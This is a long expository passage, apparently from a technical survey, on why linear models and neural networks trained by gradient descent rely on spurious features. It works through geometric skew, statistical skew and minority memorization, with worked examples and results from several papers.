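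The theorem does not give a value for $N_0$. Its proof requires the dot product of any two noise vectors to be at most $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n^6$. The typical size of this product is $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$, so meeting this bound takes on the order of $n^{12}$ noise features. For 200,000 examples, that is more than $10^{63}$ features, far more than any real model has.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient, and Sagawa and colleagues chose convenient constants rather than the best possible ones, so the effect can occur when they are not met. In the example, the two propositions give an upper bound of about 36 for the norm of the spurious solution and a lower bound of about 13 for the core solution, which is too loose to show which norm is smaller. The actual norms are 21 for the spurious solution and 47 for the core solution. In the synthetic experiment, the random-feature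 models showed the effect with only 3,000 examples and a 10% minority. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists, but it gives no usable threshold for a real dataset.

### What the argument depends on

The most important assumption is that the core feature is too noisy to fit the data alone. If the standard deviation of the core number in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, a core weight of about 1.1 would fit nearly every point, with a squared norm of about 1.3. The squared norm of the spurious solution would still be about 20, even with the minority at 5%.

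Later theory supports the importance of a strong core signal. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, studied a similar Gaussian model with *d* features and at least on the order of $n^2 \log n$ of them. They assumed that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one and very strong relative to the noise. If the two signals are equally strong and the training objective treats all examples alike, the error in a group of $n_b$ points falls exponentially with

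$$\frac{R^2\, n_b^2}{n\, d}$$

where *R* is the total signal strength, the squared length of the mean input. A model that fits every example can therefore have a very low worst-group error if the signal is strong enough. Small groups remain at a disadvantage. With 190 majority and 10 minority points, the exponent is 361 times smaller for the minority.

How well a model can predict the label from the features available to it matters more than how much information the image contains. An expert can usually tell a gull from a songbird in a photograph, so the image may contain nearly all the information needed. Yet in the reweighted experiments, the best small models misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. A large model that used the same patterns would have had to memorize those images, as the theory assumes. But a large network might learn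 cleaner patterns and so have less to memorize.

A core feature can also require a large norm for reasons other than noise. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an accurate rule based on the core feature may be more complex and so require a larger norm. The norm also grows when the core feature is small in scale. Suppose the core number in the example were exactly +0.1 or -0.1, with no noise. Fitting every point with it alone would take a weight of 10, for a squared norm of 100. The best combination of the core feature and memorization would still have a squared norm of 50, compared with 21 for the spurious solution. In one of their illustrations, Bayat and colleagues made the spurious feature five times as large while the core feature remained fully correlated with the label. The classifier used the spurious feature and memorized the minority, but it switched to the core feature when they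 removed the example-specific noise.

Another assumption is that the model is linear and receives the core, spurious and noise features separately. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relaxes part of this by letting the core and spurious features be high-dimensional and correlated with each other. How much the trained model relies on the spurious feature then depends on the regularization strength and the covariance of the data, including how much the spurious feature varies once the core feature is known. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analyzed regression on random projections of the input, so they could vary model size separately from the number of input features. They found that differences in error between groups can persist however large the model becomes. They also caution that such models often cannot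 learn even a single nonlinear neuron, so the mechanisms in real networks may differ.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks also memorize the minority with a separate set of weights. According to *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), a small portion of a network's neurons accounts for much of this memorization, and disturbing them substantially lowers accuracy on the minority but barely affects the majority. If the noise weights of the linear model's spurious solution were set to zero, it would likewise misclassify all 50 minority training points and still classify the 950 majority points correctly. This similarity makes the memorization account more plausible for networks, but it is not evidence that a smaller norm is the reason they rely on the spurious feature.

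Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object to this explanation and others like it mainly because they depend on a noisy core feature. They argue that in many real tasks the object's shape completely determines the label. If the core number in the example always equaled the label, a weight of 1 on it would fit all 1,000 points without memorizing any, so one would expect the max-margin classifier to make little use of the spurious feature. Yet in their experiments on handwritten digits, where the core features alone could separate the classes perfectly, strengthening the spurious correlation in training still made the max-margin classifier less accurate when tested with the correlation reversed.

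## Geometric skew: why the widest margin uses the spurious feature

To find out why the max-margin classifier used the spurious feature in the digit experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues set out five constraints that make a task easy. Each constraint rules out a different reason for using a spurious feature, so if a classifier still uses one when all five hold, there must be another reason.

| Constraint | What can go wrong without it |
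|---|---|
| The core features fully determine the label. | If they are noisy, the spurious feature adds useful information. |
| The core features have the same distribution in training and testing. | Test examples can lie closer to the true boundary. If that boundary is at -0.5 and the training examples are at ±2 and ±3, the max-margin boundary is at 0, and a positive test example at -0.4 is on the wrong side. |
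| Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent. | The two features might add up to 1 for every positive example and to -1 for every negative one. The max-margin classifier then uses their sum. |
| The spurious feature is a single number with two possible values in training. | Many weakly correlated spurious features can add up to a nearly perfect predictor. |
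| The input contains the core and spurious features separately. | If one input is the sum of a core and a spurious feature, it may predict the label well enough that the classifier uses it, spurious part included. |

The simplest task that meets all five has one core number, which equals the label, and one spurious number, which is +1 or -1 and agrees with the label for most examples. The dataset contains only four distinct points, however large it is. Written as (core, spurious), the majority points are (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and the minority points are (1, -1) and (-1, 1).

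On this dataset the max-margin classifier has a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0. A positive spurious weight would raise the majority points' margin and lower the minority points' margin by the same amount, so the core weight would have to grow to bring the minority back to a margin of 1. The number of examples at each point doesn't matter, so the result is the same whether the correlation is 60% or 99%. (Gradient descent stopped after a finite time does keep some spurious weight.) The easiest version of the task therefore does not reproduce what happened with the digits.

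### Larger groups take larger weights to fit

Unlike real data, the four-point dataset contains only equally easy examples. To see how real core features behave, Nagarajan and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and computed 50,000 random features of each image. They found the max-margin classifier on these features alone for datasets of different sizes. The norm of its weights grew with the number of images. The same was true for two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

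Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest core weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest core weights that give every minority example that margin. Because the minority is a small part of the data, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

The skew makes a shortcut possible. If the spurious feature is +1 or -1, a weight of 1 on it gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of -1, as in the earlier example with 1,000 points. Adding the core weights $2w_{\text{min}}$ raises the minority margins by 2, to at least 1. The whole classifier has a squared norm of

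$$1 + 4\,\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2$$

compared with $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$ for the core features alone. If the two norms are 2 and 10, the shortcut has a squared norm of 17 and the core solution one of 100. (The core weights for the minority must also not push any majority example the wrong way, which can make them slightly larger.)

### A two-dimensional example

With one core number and one spurious number, we can work out the max-margin classifier by hand. All examples in a group have the same spurious value, so only the one with the core value nearest the boundary matters. Suppose the nearest majority examples have a core value of 1 times the label, and the nearest minority examples have a core value of *k* times the label. The classifier is then the smallest pair of weights that satisfies

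$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad k\,w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1$$

where the first condition comes from the majority and the second from the minority.

| *k* | Core weight | Spurious weight | Norm | Positive minority examples it misclassifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | None with a positive core value |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | Those with a core value below 1/2 |
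| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.71 | Those with a core value below 1 |

For *k* = 1, this is the same four-point dataset as before. For *k* = 2, the minority has more margin than required, so the classifier can lower the core weight and use the spurious feature to maintain the majority's margin. For *k* = 3, the weights (1/2, 1/2) are the smallest that satisfy the majority condition, and they automatically satisfy the minority condition too. The classifier is the same as it would be with no minority examples, and moving them farther away does not change it.

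A new minority example with a core value of *v* times the label has a margin of $v\,w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}}$, which is negative when $v < w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{core}}$. With *k* = 3, the classifier therefore misclassifies a minority example at *v* = 0.9 but gives a majority example with the same core value a margin of 0.95, even though the core feature fully determines the label for both.

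However, few new examples would be this close to the boundary. If the core feature has the same distribution in every group, then on average a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of new minority examples have a core value below the smallest among the *n* minority training examples, and the classifier only makes mistakes well below that smallest value. With 10 minority training examples, its average error on new minority examples would be at most 9%. The two-dimensional example explains why the boundary tilts, but a large drop in accuracy requires more core features, which let the classifier memorize the few minority examples.

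Nagarajan and colleagues suggest correcting the tilt by requiring a larger margin on the minority. In the example with *k* = 3, margins of 3 on the minority and 1 on the majority give the weights (1, 0), which ignore the spurious feature. The correction requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

### The bounds on the spurious weight

Theorem 1 of the paper limits the spurious weight from both sides. For a task that satisfies the five constraints, with a spurious feature of +1 or -1, its informal version states that the max-margin classifier has

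$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1$$

If fitting the minority requires 1% of the norm required to fit the whole dataset, the lower bound is 0.8. Reversing the sign of the spurious feature would then lower an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If the minority requires 90% of the norm, the upper bound is about 0.11 and the classifier barely uses the spurious feature. The lower bound is positive only when the ratio of the norms is below 1/4, so at higher ratios it doesn't show that the classifier uses the spurious feature.

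The proof of the lower bound uses the shortcut. A classifier with a spurious weight *s* between 0 and 1 gets at most *s* of margin from the spurious feature, so its core weights must supply at least 1 - *s* on every example. Their norm is therefore at least $(1-s)\,\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. But the max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than the shortcut, which gives

$$w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4\,\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2} + \frac{1}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}}$$

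The upper bound follows similarly. A spurious weight of *s* reduces the margin on each minority example by *s*, so the core weights must contribute 1 + *s* on those examples, and the total weight norm still cannot exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$.

The expression from the proof squares the ratio, which makes it more informative than the informal theorem in one respect. If $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is large, the bound is positive for any ratio below about 1/2. The expression also has a second term, missing from the informal version, that matters when the core features can classify the data with a small weight norm. In the two-dimensional example with *k* = 100, the ratio is 0.01 and the informal bound would put the spurious weight at 0.8 or more, but the actual weight is 0.5. The full theorem, which Nagarajan and colleagues give in their appendix, keeps the second term and does not imply a weight that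 high. They also note that they did not try to make the bounds tight.

Suppose instead that the core value is only 0.1 for the nearest majority examples and 1 for the nearest minority examples. Then $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is 10 and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is 1. By the proof, the spurious weight is at least 0.78, and solving for the classifier gives a spurious weight of 0.82 and a core weight of 1.82. Its squared norm is about 4, compared with 100 for a classifier that uses only the core feature.

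The proof also applies when the core feature is noisy. We can use it on the earlier example of 1,000 points with a noisy core number by grouping the noise features with the core. Fitting all the points without the spurious feature requires a norm of about 6.8, while fitting the 50 minority points and keeping the others on the correct side requires about 1.9. The spurious weight must therefore be at least 0.42, and its actual value was 0.80. Memorization can thus create a geometric skew, but Nagarajan and colleagues show that a skew can also arise when the core feature is never wrong.

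### Tests on images and on a table of personal data

In the digit experiment, the spurious feature was +100 or -100, about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. The two CIFAR-10 classes gave similar results. These tests satisfy the first constraint only approximately. With 50,000 random features and at most 6,400 images, the training data would be separable under almost any labeling, so separability does not show that the features fully determine the label. For CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues used two individual classes because when they grouped all ten into two sets of five, random features predicted poorly even on ordinary test images.

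A small obesity dataset comes closer to the ideal. It describes people by 20 features, including height, weight and habits, and the task is to distinguish higher from lower levels of obesity. The spurious attribute is whether a person mainly uses public transport, which is almost unrelated to obesity in the original data. A max-margin classifier trained on that data gave this feature 0.8% of its total norm and classified every test example correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues then selected a training set in which the attribute agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A classifier trained on this set gave the feature 12% of its norm. Its accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the attribute agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed.

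The core features clearly can determine the label here, and the norm needed to fit them again grew with the number of examples. The 43% error on the minority is also far higher than a single core feature could produce with 10 minority examples. I give this test more weight than the ones with random features, though it covers only one dataset.

The evidence for neural networks is less direct because they have no single agreed definition of margin. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their starting values before the network fitted the data. This distance grew with the number of examples for a small network on digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. With a decaying learning rate, the distance leveled off on CIFAR-10, so they repeated the test with a fixed rate. Some of those runs stalled at 99% training accuracy.

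They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with colored lines drawn through them. The colors matched the class in half of the training images and indicated one of the other nine classes in the rest. Accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points on test images without this correlation. We would expect a geometric skew to cause such a drop, but the experiment does not separate its effect from other causes.

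Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They took one color channel of each photograph and divided it between blue and green. In 99.9% of the 18,000 training images, 95% of the brightness went to blue and 5% to green. The shares were reversed in the other 0.1%, about 20 images, which made them greenish. Color was unrelated to whether the picture showed a cat or a dog, yet the network's accuracy fell by 20 points or more when all test images were greenish.

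They attribute this to a less visible spurious correlation in the data. The two channels always add up to the original picture, so the sum is a reliable core feature. Blue minus green is 0.9 times the picture in bluish images and -0.9 times the picture in greenish ones. Weights that detect dogs in this difference are right for most of the training images but give the wrong sign for greenish ones. Using the difference therefore helps with nearly the whole dataset and leaves only about 20 exceptions to fit.

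This account is plausible but informal. Another possibility is that 20 images were too few for the network to learn to use the green channel. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish, which fits either explanation. A related test with digits supports the view that the imbalance between channels matters. Networks trained on digits that were mostly in one channel did badly when the digits moved to the other, while networks trained on balanced channels, or on both kinds of image, did better.

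In another experiment, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with the same faint line in every picture lost at least 27 percentage points of accuracy when the line was made brighter in testing. The line was in a channel that also contained a faint copy of the picture. As a control, Nagarajan and colleagues erased the copy, leaving only the line in that channel, and brightening the line then did not reduce accuracy. The network had evidently used the channel to recognize objects and could not separate them from the line. This violates the fifth constraint and shows how readily real images depart from the theorem's easy tasks.

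### Why the norm grows

The argument assumes that larger datasets need larger weights. Adding examples can never reduce the smallest norm that fits the data, because each one adds a condition that the weights must meet. But the norm does not always increase, and in the four-point dataset it stays at 1 however many examples there are. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain the increase, and suspect that larger datasets contain more of the rare and difficult examples.

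Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, object that the earlier paper does not specify which data distributions make its lower bound positive. They give a condition based on the distribution's tails, or how often extreme values occur. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A large group therefore has examples much closer to the boundary than a small group with the same distribution. A uniform distribution has a fixed maximum that even a moderately large group nearly reaches, so the closest examples in each group are about equally close to the boundary.

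Their Theorem 6 covers groups that all have the same shape but different means. If the majority's extremes reach farther than the minority's by more than the distance between the two group means along the spurious feature, the max-margin classifier approaches one trained without minority examples. This corresponds to *k* = 3 in the two-dimensional example. If the difference in reach becomes negligible compared with that distance, as with uniform data, the classifier approaches the one that uses only the core feature (Theorem 7).

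The first result proves that the worst-group error is higher than it would be with balanced groups, but not that it is large. In the paper's Gaussian illustration, the class means must move apart as the dataset grows to keep the data separable, and the spurious feature must be weak enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. If the size of each minority group is the square root of the majority group's size, say 100 and 10,000 examples, the spurious weight can be at most about 12% of the core weight under the paper's formula.

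Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the main features of a trained ResNet-50 for each Waterbirds group and found that they did not look uniform. This is weak evidence, since few real measurements would. Their more informative result came from a linear classifier on only four such features, which still had a worst-group accuracy of 66% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA. Low worst-group accuracy therefore did not require thousands of inputs to the final layer.

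Tails also cannot make the norm grow without limit on an easy task with a true gap between the classes. If some fixed set of core weights gives every possible example a margin of at least 1, no training set requires a norm larger than the norm of those weights. Once the minority is large enough to include examples near the gap, fitting it takes almost as much norm as fitting all the examples, and the skew disappears. How large it must be depends on how rare the difficult examples are. As far as these papers report, nobody has measured that rarity for the standard image datasets.

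Removing the skew may not be enough to make a classifier reliable in new settings. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset with no correlation they could think of between its interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on data from a new distribution than on data like the training set.

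## Statistical skew: why gradient descent is slow to drop the spurious feature

A classifier can also rely on the spurious feature without any geometric skew, because training stops after a finite time. On the four-point dataset, the max-margin classifier has a spurious weight of 0 regardless of the majority fraction, and gradient descent approaches this classifier as training continues. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples drawn from the four points, the spurious share of the weights appeared to level off, at a higher value for stronger correlations. They attribute this to a statistical skew, in which the greater frequency of majority examples makes gradient descent learn the spurious correlation early and unlearn it slowly.

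### The first updates follow the correlation

When all weights are zero, every example has the same loss and the same influence on the update, so the first step moves the weights along the average of label times input. The core number always equals the label, so their product averages 1. The spurious number agrees with the label for a fraction *p* of the examples and disagrees for the rest, so its product with the label averages *p* - (1 - *p*) = 2*p* - 1. With a 90% majority, the spurious weight starts out growing 0.8 times as fast as the core weight, and with balanced groups it does not grow.

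Both weights increase the margin of majority examples, so that margin grows faster than the minority's, and each majority example loses influence on the gradient sooner. The spurious weight stops growing when this loss of influence exactly offsets the larger number of majority examples.

The first steps do more harm when the spurious feature is larger. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyzed networks in a regime where they behave almost linearly in their weights. If the strength of the spurious feature times 2*p* - 1 exceeds the strength of the core feature, the expected margin of every minority example is negative early in training. Similarly, if the spurious number in the four-point dataset is +*B* or -*B* instead of +1 or -1, the minority starts out misclassified when $(2p-1)B^2$ is greater than 1. For a 90% majority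 (*p* = 0.9), this means a *B* above about 1.12.

### An exact solution for four points

For *B* = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues worked out the whole course of training. They used the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like the logistic loss once the margin *m* is large, and started from zero weights. They made the steps infinitely small, so time *t* corresponds to the number of steps times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, *t* = 1,000 corresponds to 10,000 steps.

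The majority margin is $m_{\text{maj}} = w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ and the minority margin is $m_{\text{min}} = w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}}$. Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_{\text{core}}}{dt} = p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}} + (1-p)\,e^{-m_{\text{min}}}, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{spu}}}{dt} = p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}} - (1-p)\,e^{-m_{\text{min}}}$$

Adding the two equations eliminates the minority term:

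$$\frac{dm_{\text{maj}}}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}}$$

Subtracting them gives the same equation for the minority margin, with 1 - *p* in place of *p*. The groups separate like this because the points (1, 1) and (1, -1) are at right angles, so training on one does not change the margin of the other. Multiplying both sides by $e^{m_{\text{maj}}}$ shows that $e^{m_{\text{maj}}}$ grows at the constant rate 2*p*. It starts at 1, so

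$$m_{\text{maj}} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad m_{\text{min}} = \ln(1+2(1-p)t)$$

The core weight is half the sum of these margins and the spurious weight is half their difference. Their ratio is

$$\frac{w_{\text{spu}}}{w_{\text{core}}} = \frac{m_{\text{maj}} - m_{\text{min}}}{m_{\text{maj}} + m_{\text{min}}}$$

The table gives the values for *p* = 0.9.

| *t* | Loss | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio |
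|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Between *t* = 1,000 and *t* = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, while the ratio only halves. The ratio would not fall to 0.01 until *t* reached about $10^{48}$. It also depends strongly on the majority fraction. At *t* = 1,000, the ratio is 0.03 for a 60% majority and 0.43 for a 99% majority.

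The logarithm explains both patterns. The minority margin grows along the same curve as the majority margin but, for *p* = 0.9, takes nine times as long to reach any given value. On a logarithmic curve, being late by a factor of nine means being lower by ln 9, about 2.2, however long training lasts. The spurious weight is half of this gap, so it approaches

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and stays there. The core weight keeps growing like ln *t*, and the ratio falls only because the core weight grows.

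Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the slowness to later gradients that are too weak to remove the spurious weight in any reasonable time. This is slightly inaccurate here, because no later gradient lowers the spurious weight under the exponential loss. The core weight's growth slows instead, since its rate equals the loss. Under the logistic loss, the spurious weight does peak at about 1.14 for *p* = 0.9 and then drift back toward 1.10, but the ratio at *t* = 1,000 is again 0.17.

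The classifier still gets all four points right, because the minority margin is positive as soon as training begins. It misclassifies new minority examples only if they differ from the training data. At *t* = 1,000, it misclassifies a minority example if the core feature multiplied by the label is below 0.17. It also misclassifies ordinary minority examples if the spurious feature is about six times as large as in training. At *t* = 1,000,000, the spurious feature would have to be about twelve times as large. Stopping sooner makes the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight larger in this example, although early stopping can help when a model would otherwise memorize the minority.

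A geometric skew can be considerably worse than a statistical skew. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the max-margin classifier had a permanent ratio of 1/2 when the nearest minority examples were twice as far from the boundary as the nearest majority examples. With a 90% majority, the ratio from statistical skew falls below 1/2 by about *t* = 7.

### The general bound

Theorem 2 of the same paper extends the result to any task that meets the five constraints, including tasks with many core features. The dataset must have no geometric skew, which the full version ensures by requiring the core features to have the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples. For a spurious feature of +*B* or -*B*, the informal version states that

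$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\right) \;\le\; \frac{w_{\text{spu}}(t)\,B}{|w_{\text{core}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{core}}|} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right)$$

The fraction in the middle is the spurious feature's contribution to the model's output on a training example, relative to that of the core features. Ω and *O* mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors once *t* is large enough. Both bounds shrink like 1/ln *t* and are zero for balanced groups.

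The general result of Soudry and colleagues already implied slow convergence, but it did not explain why convergence depends on the strength of the spurious correlation. Theorem 2 adds that dependence. The upper bound comes from the same balance as in the four-point example. The spurious weight times *B* cannot exceed half of ln(*p*/(1 - *p*)), because above that value the minority points would lower the weight more than the majority points raise it.

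The bounds are loose. For the four points with *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 1,000, the proof only places the ratio between about 0.02 and 0.32, and the exact value is 0.17. As *p* approaches 1, the numerator of the upper bound grows without limit, while the numerator of the lower bound never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The full lower bound also weakens when the max-margin classifier gives some training examples a much larger margin than others, as one would expect with real images. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the 1/ln *t* rate than for the size of the effect on any particular dataset.

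Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that geometric and statistical skews probably account for all failures of linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on these easy tasks, since their upper bounds imply that the spurious weight approaches zero when both skews disappear. They expect additional causes in neural networks and on harder tasks.

### Step size and optimizer

The 1/ln *t* rate applies to gradient descent with a fixed step size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that for linear models with the exponential loss, larger steps that compensate for the vanishing gradients improve the rate to $\log(t)/\sqrt{t}$. In the four-point example, dividing the gradient by the loss makes the core weight grow at a constant rate of 1, and training reaches the state in the last row of the table after about 13 units of time instead of a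 million.

The practical effect of changing the optimizer is less clear. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch, and found that Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on datasets with spurious features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) placed a spurious pixel in 90% or 95% of the images and found that SGD did better than Adam when the pixel was faint, but that a brighter pixel hurt SGD more than it hurt Adam or Muon, a newer optimizer. These comparisons do not isolate the statistical skew. *The Rich and the Simple* attributes Adam's advantage to learning a richer set of features, which is a different explanation from faster convergence.

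### Duplicating the majority

In ordinary data, a larger majority usually creates both skews. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by changing how often examples appear but not which examples the dataset contains.

Duplicating an example does not affect the max-margin classifier, because the copy only repeats a margin constraint the weights must already meet. But the loss is an average over examples, so ten copies contribute ten times as much to the gradient as one. Because an example's influence is proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, ten copies have the same influence as one copy with a margin lower by ln 10, about 2.3. This difference matters a lot when margins are around 1. It hardly matters when they are in the hundreds, but gradient descent takes an extremely long time to produce margins that large.

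Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear classifiers on separable data. Weighting the examples, which has the same effect as duplicating them, changes the constant in front of the 1/log *t* rate but not the rate itself or the limit. The constant depends on a term that measures how far the weights are from the mixture of examples that determines the max-margin boundary. For the four points, that mixture is half majority and half minority, so the term is zero when the groups are balanced and grows with the imbalance.

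The first duplication experiment used 30,000 images from the two-class digit task. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image and added a second channel whose pixels were either all off or all on. The channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed a control dataset with no skew of either kind. To create a second dataset, they duplicated the images whose channel matched the label until those outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. They then trained a small fully connected network on each dataset.

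The tests varied the brightness of the second channel and reversed its correlation with the label. The network trained with duplicates was more vulnerable to these changes. Since both datasets contained the same distinct images, a shortage of varied minority examples cannot explain the difference. If both networks made the same number of passes over their data, the one with duplicates took more than five times as many steps, which according to the linear theory should have reduced its reliance on the channel.

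A second experiment with a ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR-10 images with colored lines. Nagarajan and colleagues used only 5,000 photographs, combined each with all ten line patterns, and duplicated the images whose lines matched their class until they outnumbered the rest by about nine to one. This evidence is less clean because even the network trained on the control dataset was not fully robust to changes in the lines. They suspect this is partly due to how neural networks learn representations.

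Both experiments show that frequency alone can increase a network's reliance on a spurious feature, but not that the slow growth of margins is the reason. A network also learns its features during training, and frequent examples may shape those features early on.

The obesity data can test the linear theory more closely. Nagarajan and colleagues built two training sets of 500 records in which the majority and minority had the same number of distinct people, then used duplicates to raise the majority's share to 75% in one and 85% in the other. They trained a linear classifier for up to 10,000 passes, far more than it needed to reach zero training error. The share of the weights on public transport fell toward zero very slowly, and more slowly in the set with the larger majority. The 10,000 passes are about 156,000 steps, but with a step size of 0.01 that is a *t* of only about 1,600.

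*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a nonlinear model. A two-layer network learns a simple spurious feature first, and the majority's large margins then slow further learning. In simulations with a weaker correlation, the network eventually learned the core feature too but did not fully forget the spurious one.

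## Margin maximization without more parameters than examples

A model with fewer weights than training examples can still memorize the minority if the minority is small enough. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue on this basis in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that overparameterization is not the underlying cause of reliance on spurious features. They attribute this reliance to gradient descent's tendency to maximize margins, which they show can do harm even when the core feature determines the label exactly.

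### A perfect core feature among noise

In their data model, the label *y* is +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the spurious attribute *a* agrees with it with probability *ρ*. Each input consists of *d* numbers:

$$x = [\,B\,a,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2})$$

The first number is the spurious feature, scaled up by a constant *B* > 1. The second is the core feature, which equals the label, and the other *d* - 2 are random noise. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives every example a margin of 1, so a classifier can label every example correctly without the spurious feature or the noise. But a weight of only 1/*B* on the spurious feature changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature.

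Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples, with *d* = 300, *B* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.9, and tested it on data with the correlation reversed (*ρ* = 0.1). The classifier got every training example right, but its test accuracy was below 40% and was still below chance after 50,000 passes over the training data. It got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority examples.

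The noise adds a normally distributed amount to the margin of a new example, so we can calculate from these two accuracies how much the classifier relied on each feature. Measured in standard deviations of that amount, an accuracy of 90% means that the core and spurious contributions add up to about 1.28, and an accuracy of 30% means that the core contribution minus the spurious one is about -0.52. The spurious feature therefore contributed about 0.90 and the core feature about 0.38, less than half as much.

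### How noise weights fit the minority

A classifier that uses the spurious feature needs another way to fit the *k* minority examples. The proof fits them by setting the noise weights to a small constant *γ* times the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This sum includes each minority example's own noise vector, which raises that example's margin by about *γd*. The other vectors in the sum are unrelated to the example and change its margin by a random amount of typical size $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. A majority example's margin gets only this kind of random change. The increase in the minority's margins is therefore proportional to *d*, while the random change to the majority's margins grows only with the square root of *d*.

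With 10 minority examples and 10,000 noise features, for instance, *γ* = 0.0002 raises each minority margin by about 2 and shifts majority margins by about 0.06. If the spurious weight is 1/*B*, the minority margins go from -1 to about 1 and the majority margins stay near 1. The squared norm of this classifier is approximately

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

For *B* = 30 this is about 0.005, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. The core feature needs a larger weight here because it is small in scale, not because it is noisy.

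Theorem 1 of the paper covers the max-margin classifier for *n* examples. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, for every $n > N_0$, if

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

then with probability at least $1 - \frac{1}{3n}$,

$$B\,w_{\text{spu}} > w_{\text{core}}$$

The spurious feature then contributes more to the output than the core feature does. On new minority examples, the two features push the output in opposite directions, so the average margin is negative and accuracy is at most 50%.

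To prove this, Puli and colleagues compare the construction above with the smallest-norm classifier that relies at least as much on the core feature as on the spurious one. That classifier may also use noise, so its squared norm can be well below 1. They show that this squared norm is at least about 10*k*/*d* when *d* is much larger than *k*. The construction's squared norm is only 4*k*/*d* plus the small amount added by the spurious weight, so the max-margin classifier must rely more on the spurious feature than on the core one.

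Corollary 1 applies the theorem to models with fewer parameters than examples. If *d* = *τn* for some *τ* below 1, the same conclusion holds as long as

$$k < n \times \min\left\{\frac{1}{10},\; \frac{\tau}{C_1 \log(3n)}\right\}$$

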